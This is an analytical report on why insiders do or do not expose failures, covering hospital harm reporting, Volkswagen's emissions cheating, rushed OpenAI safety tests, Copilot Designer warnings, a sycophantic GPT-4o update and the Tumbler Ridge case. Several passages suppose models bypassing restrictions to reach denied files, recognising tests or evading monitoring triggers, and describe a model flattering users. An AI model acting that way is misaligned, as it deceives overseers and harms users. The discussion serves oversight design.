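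The first method was the hospitals' own voluntary reporting. The second used software to search the diagnostic codes that hospitals assign at discharge, using a set of Patient Safety Indicators. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers search patient records for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and investigate each one to see whether care harmed the patient. A doctor then checks their conclusions.

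American Medical News (2011) published the counts by severity:

| Worst effect on the patient | Record review | Discharge codes | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm that needed treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary harm that prolonged the stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent harm | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Emergency needing life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

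Staff reports accounted for four of the 393 events, about 1%, and for none of the deaths. The total of 393 is the sum of the three counts, so it may include some events twice, but the share from staff reports would still be small without the duplicates. At one of the hospitals, Classen and colleagues also had a separate team review everything known about each patient. Measured against that review, the trigger tool had identified 95% of the harmed patients, the discharge codes 6% and staff reports none.

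The 1% here and the inspector general's 14% come from different hospitals, patients and definitions of harm, so neither is a standard reporting rate. A hospital manager who read only incident reports would guess a rate far higher than either.

An AI company that asked staff to report "incidents" could run into the same problem. An engineer might watch a model get around a restriction to finish a task and not report it, because nobody made an obvious mistake, the harm was slight and the model had done it before. Hospital staff apparently left out events for all three reasons.

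The comparison is unfair to hospital staff in one respect, because much of the harm to patients is unavoidable. The inspector general judged only 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample preventable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. A nurse who does not report a known side effect may be sensible, but an engineer has less reason to dismiss a model's odd behaviour, because nobody has decades of experience with what it leads to.

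For the same reason, it would be harder to count what AI staff miss. Doctors broadly agree on what septic shock looks like in a patient's record, but reviewers of a company's logs would have no equally settled definition of misaligned behaviour and might overlook the same things as the staff. Hospital staff who fill in a form are also making a routine internal report without accusing anyone in particular, so the hospital figures are weak evidence of whether people would report their own employer's wrongdoing.

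### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

Volkswagen's engineers knew about the problem with the company's diesel cars because they had designed it. US regulators measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. In 2006, while Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, supervisors realised that the engine could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, and still appeal to enough customers.

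Engineers therefore wrote software that detected when the car was following the test schedule. The car's emissions controls worked well enough to meet the limit during a test, but the software made them much less effective on the road, where the car could emit up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) reports that about 590,000 of these cars were sold in the US.

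Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to test three cars with portable equipment. In March 2014 the team reported that two of them, both Volkswagens, had emitted up to about 40 times the limit. By then, engineers had been working on the software for nearly eight years, and the cars had been on sale for about five.

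The measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. California's air regulator questioned Volkswagen repeatedly and ran more tests. Employees falsely blamed driving patterns and technical faults, among other things, and offered repairs that left the real cause in place. Regulators eventually threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, at a meeting in California, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. The company formally admitted the cheating two weeks later.

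### Who at Volkswagen knew

The statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department gives the most detailed account. In May 2006 an engineer emailed colleagues to warn that a similar function, borrowed from Audi, existed only to beat the test and could not be used in the American cars in that form. That autumn, junior engineers objected to the software with their supervisors' support. They took the matter to the head of engine development, who decided at a November meeting to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

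More people learned of the software in 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this in a document to two senior supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. The engineers then improved the software by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning, because the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Some employees objected again, but one of the same supervisors approved the change in April 2013.

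About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents in 2015 as Volkswagen prepared to confess. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the outside engineering firm IAV also knew that the cars did not meet the standards, and it helped design and test the software.

The plea agreement does not give the number of people who understood the software before 2014, but they included several supervisors and the engineers who built it or objected to it. The agreement may omit facts that would damage Volkswagen. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* points out that the agreement relies heavily on an investigation by a law firm Volkswagen had hired.

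It mentions no employee who told a regulator before August 2015 and does not explain why, though the events suggest some likely reasons. Engineers had raised the matter internally, and the people who could have stopped the project heard them and approved it. Anyone who then reported it outside the company would have had to describe a scheme that they or their close colleagues had helped to carry out. The employees who deleted documents did so partly to protect themselves from legal consequences.

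At least a fifth of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing, so complicity doesn't always keep people quiet. But Volkswagen's scheme had every feature that makes fraud relatively easy for staff to expose. It was intentional, left records, continued for years and broke a clear rule. The case shows that insiders can stay silent for years under these conditions, but one case can't show how often they do.

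An AI company could do something similar by training a model to pass a known safety test without making it any safer. Its researchers, like Volkswagen's engineers, would then know that the test result was misleading. The comparison fails if a model learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because staff might then know no more than the regulator.

Outsiders would also find it harder to catch an AI company than a carmaker. The West Virginia team needed a few cars that anyone could buy and a legal limit to compare their readings with. Outsiders can't obtain a model that a company keeps for internal use, and no instrument measures misalignment as directly as a sensor measures exhaust. The cars also polluted heavily in ordinary driving, while a model might misbehave rarely. If it did so in one task in a thousand, a tester who watched 100 independent tasks would have only about a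 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

### How many employees report what they recognise

Surveys of employees give much higher reporting rates than the hospital studies. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. A median of 65% had observed misconduct in the previous year, and 72% of those observers said they had reported it. Of those who reported, 46% said they had suffered retaliation.

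American employees have become less likely to report. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025) gives a reporting rate of 64% in 2023, down from 71% in 2020 and 75% in 2017.

Other surveys give lower figures. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* describes a May 2024 Gallup survey of 21,543 US employees, in which only 43% of those who knew of unethical behaviour said they had reported it. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, found that half of witnesses report what they see.

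The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The Global Business Ethics Survey lists specific kinds of misconduct, and 46% of its American respondents had seen at least one. Gallup found that 23% had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour by colleagues or a manager. The two surveys differ in other ways, but a list probably reminds people of things they would not otherwise have called misconduct. A list of reportable events might help a nurse in the same way.

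All these surveys leave out anyone who saw misconduct without recognising it. They measure the fourth step of the detection chain, reporting, only among people who say they completed the third, recognition. A hospital could therefore have a 72% reporting rate in such a survey and still miss most of the harm to its patients.

Employees who stay silent are about as likely to expect reporting to be useless as to fear the consequences. In the Gallup survey, 22% of them thought nobody would act and 20% feared retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute surveyed more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries (The Star, *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported*, 2024), and the two reasons tied at 34% each (Free Malaysia Today, *Ethical misconduct at work ‘not always reported’*, 2024). Legal protection addresses only the fear of consequences. An engineer who had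 watched Volkswagen's managers dismiss the 2006 objections would have had good reason to think another report pointless.

Senior people are not consistently more likely to report concerns. Gallup found that among people who knew of unethical behaviour, 55% of leaders and managers had reported it, compared with 39% of other employees. But in EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said they had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members may have had more concerns in the first place.

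People also overestimate how likely they are to report misconduct. The consultancy EY cites a 2024 Ethisphere report in which 93% of employees said they would report misconduct, but only half of those who had seen any had done so. An AI company that asks its staff whether they would speak up should expect a similar overestimate. The surveys are only a rough guide to how staff would report AI failures, since they cover everything from insults to securities fraud, and few respondents probably had to judge a technical danger that experts dispute.

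### Looking for harm without waiting for a report

Independent measurement worked in both cases because it did not depend on the step at which reporting had failed. Investigators could find infections in patients' records even if nurses had not thought them reportable, and the West Virginia team could measure diesel emissions without a Volkswagen engineer's confession.

California's regulator still needed an insider. It had the road measurements for 17 months before an employee revealed the cause. That employee was also safer than an engineer with the same information would have been in 2006, because the regulator already had evidence that something was wrong. Outside measurement may therefore catch what staff miss and also make them more willing to report.

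AI companies could adapt the trigger tool to their own logs. Reviewers might search for every case where a system denied a model access to a file and the model then reached it by another route, and examine each one whether or not an engineer had reported it. Embedded evaluators could do this work if the company gave them complete logs. The method would still miss behaviour for which nobody had thought of a trigger. And unlike the infections that doctors look for, a model with information about the triggers might avoid setting them off.

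## Rushed safety tests at OpenAI

The people running a safety test know when their company cuts it short, because they know how much time they wanted, how much they got and which results are missing. Employees should therefore be better at exposing rushed tests than almost any other AI failure. OpenAI insiders have publicly described one skipped safety review and two periods of rushed testing between 2022 and 2025, though it is doubtful that much changed as a result.

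### What a safety test involves

Before a company evaluates a new model, it has to decide which dangers to look for and which results would stop the release. Testers then need enough time, and access to the version customers will use. They might ask the model for help growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a network, and have experts judge whether the answers would help an attacker. Someone with the authority to delay the release then reads the results and decides whether to delay it.

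OpenAI published its own version of this procedure, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. An advisory group reviews safety reports and sends them to the executives and the board. The executives decide, but the board can reverse their decision, as Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

A rushed test leaves ordinary office records, such as a calendar with testing starting a week before the launch, messages from managers asking for results by Friday, a final report missing the result of a planned test, or an approval dated after the release. A project manager with no training in AI safety could spot any of these, and a launch involves so many people that somebody usually will. The first two steps of the detection chain, leaving a trace and having someone see it, are therefore rarely the obstacle.

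### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India. It did so without approval from the joint safety board it had set up with OpenAI to review AI systems before release. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation *The New Yorker* published in April 2026.

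Members of the public saw signs of trouble early. Fortune (2023) reported that an early version of Bing's chatbot told Gupta, a user in India, "You are alone and powerless". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the idea futile. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out that hardly anyone paid attention until Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023 and journalists had similar conversations. Microsoft then told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models".

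Users couldn't tell which model they were talking to, and it isn't certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. They also had no way of knowing that a safety board should have approved the test, which only insiders knew.

One of them told a member of OpenAI's board. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the employee stopped the director in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting where Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned the missing approval. The public heard about it only in June 2024, about a year and a half after the test, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers of the *Right to Warn* letter, spoke to the *New York Times*.

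He said only that some staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that confidentiality agreements might explain why he and his colleagues offered so little detail. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate.

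Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam Online. Board approvals are a matter of record, so one dated document might have settled the argument on the first day. Without one, outsiders had to decide whether to believe Kokotajlo or Microsoft.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its new framework. In July, three people familiar with the testing told the *Washington Post* (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers completed all the tests in one week, although employees complained.

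Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the launch had been stressful for the company's teams but that it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to do more safety work. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed anonymously that testing had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week had been enough to complete the tests.

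He also described some precautions. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the advisory group that there would be little time to study the results.

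The fallback plan makes the party less damning, because OpenAI could have celebrated on the chosen day whichever version it launched. An employee who saw the invitation but did not know about the plan might have judged the company too harshly. But the plan would protect the public only if the testers and the advisory group could recognise an alarming result in the very little time they had.

The two sides agreed on the main fact, that testing took a week. Many of the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated a framework it was publicly proud of as an afterthought.

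Other former employees made broader complaints, which are weaker evidence about this launch. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had left in February, before OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

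### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testing groups only days to evaluate new models. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper about the shorter deadlines and said the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The company had previously allowed months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4. Some researchers inside OpenAI also said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

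This time the warning came five days before OpenAI launched the model, o3, while some testers were still working on it. The public had learned about the India test after about a year and a half, and about GPT-4o's testing after two months. Three cases are too few to establish a trend toward earlier warnings. But OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements with departing staff, which may have made people more willing to talk.

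The sources also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an intermediate version of a model, and then developed the model further before releasing it. A former member of the technical staff called this bad practice. It is harder to notice than a short deadline, because an employee has to know both which version the testers used and which one customers received.

The other complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised material. Testers do this to find out what a determined attacker might get from the model. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but its safety report on o3-mini included a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o, as The Decoder pointed out. Outsource Accelerator quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that "the public deserves to know" if the company was not following through on its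 commitment.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Most of the outside red-teamers whom Sherwood News interviewed after the release of the o1 model in September 2024 thought OpenAI's testing process was robust and well planned. They spoke before the *Financial Times* report, and red-teamers who worked on different models may have had very different amounts of time.

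### What would a longer test have found?

Employees can establish that a test took a week, that a board never approved a release, or that managers set the launch date before seeing the results, but they usually can't show that a longer test would have found anything.

After the chatbot tested in India had strange conversations with journalists, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", *Fortune* reported. If he was right, the safety board might have approved the India test without learning of the problem. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. A team with a week might well have missed them.

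Automation further complicates the comparison because it can let testers do more in a week. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and testers have a 10% chance of finding it in any given week. They would have about a 94% chance of finding it over 26 weeks (1 − 0.9²⁶), compared with 10% in a single week. If automation let them do five weeks' work in one, their chance in a single week would rise to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). To reach 94% in a week, they would have to work 26 times as fast.

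These numbers are invented, and an employee is unlikely to know the real ones. Software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2022. But software probably speeds up existing tests more than the search for unknown dangers. An employee's report that testing time has fallen from six months to a week therefore gives good reason to ask questions, but does not show that the model is unsafe.

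OpenAI's account of a 2026 model suggests that extra testing can matter. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company wrote that preliminary evidence suggested its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that further evaluations had led it to believe Astra did reach that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the classification required stronger safeguards.

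The company also said safeguards were guiding the pace of its development. Insiders do not seem to have given the press testing times for 2026 models that can be compared with the figures from 2024 and 2025, so the public cannot easily tell whether OpenAI now allows more time for testing in general or took particular care over Astra.

An employee may not need to prove that a skipped test made a model dangerous. In 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that if this was true, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and his opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume. But his principle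 is sensible, because a company that skips a review does not know at the time whether the model will turn out to be safe.

### How a published promise helps

When a company publishes a safety framework, staff who complain about a short test can cite a written rule as well as their professional opinion. Adler could point to a commitment and ask whether OpenAI had kept it, without having to prove that o3-mini was dangerous.

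This mainly helps with recognition, the third step of the detection chain. It may also help with the fourth, since accusing a company of breaking its word takes less technical confidence than accusing it of endangering the public. There is sometimes also a legal reason to listen to such an accusation. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

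Whether an employee can prove that a company broke a promise depends largely on how precise the promise is. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. The researchers assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, so a low score does not mean that a company tests badly. But if a company promises only to test "as appropriate", an employee who was given three days to test can't prove that it broke its promise.

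A framework may also exempt the model in question. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report. When security researchers raised concerns, it pointed to its framework, which covered only releases that had "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks no existing report addressed, according to CyberScoop. An employee who thought GPT-4.1 needed a new report would first have had to argue that it might cross a threshold, which is hard to do without safety test results.

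A company can also change its safety commitments. In the same month, OpenAI revised its framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI may have had good reasons, but an employee who later noticed that nobody was running the old tests would no longer have had a breach to report. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company does not list and explain its changes, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

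Staff also have to know what the company has promised. One former OpenAI employee complained in 2025 of never being able to tell what the company had promised, whether it had followed through or who was working on it. Murati, a former OpenAI executive, testified in 2026 that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, Futurism reported. A junior tester who heard the same thing might reasonably have assumed that the missing review was allowed. The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but the case was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled anyone about safety reviews.

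### Why the reports changed so little

The fifth step, getting someone to act, was the weakest in all three cases. Microsoft launched its chatbot worldwide about three months after the strange conversations in India. After the complaints about GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing. The member of its preparedness team recalled people saying "Let's not do it again". Nine months later, eight people told the *Financial Times* that testers had only days to run their tests.

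They could take the complaint to a newspaper, which could embarrass OpenAI, but they could not easily have taken it to anyone who could delay a release for more testing. Britain and the United States had no binding rules on such testing in April 2025, and, as Kokotajlo told the *Financial Times*, no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

Rushed tests may become harder for some employees to notice. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, argued that no single team now had a complete view of the work.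 If that is right, the biology testers might know that they had three weeks without knowing that the cybersecurity testers had two days. Each group would still notice its own deadline, but fewer people could compare the full schedule with the framework.

Outsiders with access to the company could make that comparison. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in embedded evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and that the rules provide for discussions with employees. A tester with too little time could then tell an evaluator who understands the problem and doesn't work for the same manager, without having to leak to a newspaper. The evaluators can't order OpenAI to postpone a launch either, but they could ask for the test plan and dates before the launch rather than two months after it.

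## Warnings that managers overruled

The testers who had one week for GPT-4o worried about what they might have missed. In other cases, an employee finds a problem and tells the company, but the managers who hear about it decide to carry on. The first four steps of the detection chain have then worked, at least inside the company, and the outcome depends on the fifth.

Volkswagen concealed its cheating from regulators, but managers can also overrule a warning without hiding anything. In these disputes of judgement, managers and staff know much the same facts but disagree about how serious a problem is or what to do about it. A leaked document can expose a concealed fact, but in such a dispute it may prove only that two people disagreed.

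### Copilot Designer's violent and sexual images

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who did not help build its image generator, Copilot Designer. The product used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model to turn written prompts into pictures. Jones looked for faults in it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from his *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with several earlier letters attached.

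On 1 December 2023 Jones told his superiors that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. They had him report it in the company's system for security incidents. Microsoft replied the same day, in a message Jones later gave to GeekWire, that the problem did not seem to affect its network or accounts. It suggested that he tell OpenAI through OpenAI's website, and closed the case. He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing.

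Five days later, Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He told Microsoft, which had an observer on that board, about the letter. His manager then told him that the legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it, but says he never received the explanation.

On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the attorney general of Washington state. Sexually explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift had just spread online, and the news site 404 Media had linked them to a group that commonly used a Microsoft image tool. In February he met staff of the Senate's commerce committee and published a post that received over 70,000 views on an internal Microsoft forum. On 6 March he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade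 Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. He gave the board committee more than 200 examples of worrying images.

Some of these images required no trick. The prompt "car accident" produced a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and a request for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles kept producing realistic pictures. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer. When Microsoft refused, he asked it to at least add a warning and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

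### What Microsoft answered and what it changed

Microsoft told GeekWire in January that it had investigated Jones's technique and found that the technique did not bypass the safety filters in any Microsoft image product. OpenAI said the same about its own systems. Microsoft also said it had advised Jones to use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones replied that he had used those channels, and quoted the message closing his case. The companies' statements did not describe their tests, so outsiders had no good way to tell who was right about the technique.

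Microsoft's answer also dealt with only part of the complaint. A user who gets a sexualised picture from a harmless prompt has not bypassed anything, and OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced such pictures from harmless prompts. After the March letters, a Tom's Hardware reporter tried the product and confirmed that there was a serious problem (*Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*).

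The remaining dispute was about how much the images mattered. A manager could reasonably have thought that every image generator produced some offensive pictures and that Microsoft should improve its filters without withdrawing a popular product. The refusal to add a warning or change the age rating is harder to defend, since either would have taken little effort. Jones also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the same faults (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If so, Microsoft's partner had already shown that these faults could be fixed.

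Two days after the March letters, The Decoder relayed a CNBC report that Copilot had begun to block several of the prompts Jones had criticised, including "pro choice" and the one about teenagers with rifles, but still produced violent car crashes and copyrighted Disney characters. Microsoft said it adjusted its filters constantly, but Jones had been complaining internally for three months, and the timing suggests that publicity prompted the new blocks. The FTC confirmed it had received his letter but does not seem to have taken any public action.

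Poor record-keeping may explain some of the delay. According to Jones's letter to the board, emails reporting concerns to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to five people, and nobody who sent one received a tracking number. A senior leader of Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. Some managers may therefore never have considered his early reports. But Jones also met the product's senior managers, so by March they had heard his warning and overruled it.

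In late 2023 Josh McDuffie, an artist outside Microsoft, found prompts that made one of the company's image generators produce pictures of politicians' mangled heads. He submitted one to a programme that pays people for finding faults, but Microsoft rejected it because it was not a security vulnerability, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*. The security staff who closed Jones's case had reasoned similarly. Anyone with the app could find the faults, so Jones's position gave him little advantage in detecting them. But as an employee he could also report that Microsoft had known about them for months.

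### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

Unlike Jones, who had pictures to show, some testers of a GPT-4o update in the spring of 2025 had only a feeling that something was wrong. OpenAI heard their concerns but released the update anyway, as it explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began to release the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

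OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and separate tests of its safety. Experienced staff had also talked to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users had received the new version in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product.

The automated tests of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

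By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how users complained that the model was obsequious. No insider seems to have warned the public before they did. An employee who called a journalist on Friday could have said that some colleagues had doubts, but within two days users had examples of the obsequious behavior.

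### Why an impression loses to a good score

Someone who feels that a model is slightly off has to persuade colleagues who are looking at good results. Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies train AI models, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. It adds that odd models are common in development and that testers can start to doubt their own impressions. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the scores over the testers.

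Ignoring a vague impression can be reasonable. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw. Testers feel that something is off in half of the flawed updates, but also in a fifth of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an update is flawed, given that testers feel uneasy, is:

P(flawed | unease) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 22%

The risk is twice as high given the testers' unease, but a manager who releases the update anyway will still be right nearly four times out of five.

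Suppose the A/B test goes well. If the manager believes that 90% of good updates pass such a test and only 30% of flawed ones do, the result lowers the estimated risk from 22% to about 8%. But many people like flattery, so a flattering model may be as likely to pass as a good one, in which case the estimate stays at 22%. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which its A/B tests also measured, so the test rewarded some of the same behaviour that had gone wrong in training.

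Whether a 22% chance of a flaw is too high depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Waiting is better if releasing a flawed update does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as delaying a good one (0.78 / 0.22). Delaying a personality change by a few weeks does users very little harm, while a bad update reaches hundreds of millions of people. A manager could therefore agree that the testers were probably mistaken and still have good reason to wait.

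The numbers are invented, and the most important one is how often testers feel uneasy about a good update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it did not say whether testers had raised similar doubts about the others. If they raised doubts every time, their doubts about this update were weak evidence that it was flawed.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. The promise gives testers a rule to cite when they are worried, but someone still has to decide whether a concern is serious enough to block a release. A new test is easier to enforce, but it only helps with a fault the company already knows about.

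### A flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, five children and a teacher, according to the broadcaster DW.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI had considered calling the police about the suspect in June 2025. An automated system had flagged scenarios of gun violence that she described to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and the company banned her account.

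OpenAI said it reported users to the police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that standard. It weighed the danger against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit could cause. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company was particularly worried about the effect of "overenforcement" on young people and their families.

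The worry about false alarms is partly justified, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 accounts in a year, of which ten belong to future attackers. Reviewers suspect eight of the ten, but also 5% of the others, or about 500 people. If the company reports every suspect, only about one report in 63 will concern a future attacker. Some people would accept 500 unnecessary police visits for eight chances to prevent a killing, but others would not want a chatbot company to make that choice for them.

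Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a low threshold would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same standard would presumably apply to emails and text messages. He argues that the public should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, rather than by what happened later.

That is a fair test of the individual reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the rule itself was good. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it may well not have been imminent in June. A rule that requires an imminent threat will tend to miss people who plan slowly, even when reviewers clearly see the danger.

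OpenAI has since changed the rule. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that it had begun loosening its criteria several months earlier. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them, and experts in mental health and behaviour helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the company now interprets this more flexibly. The same month, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

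O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but the company found this account only after the police had named her. Employees could not have warned anyone about its conversations, because neither they nor the company's software had connected them to her.

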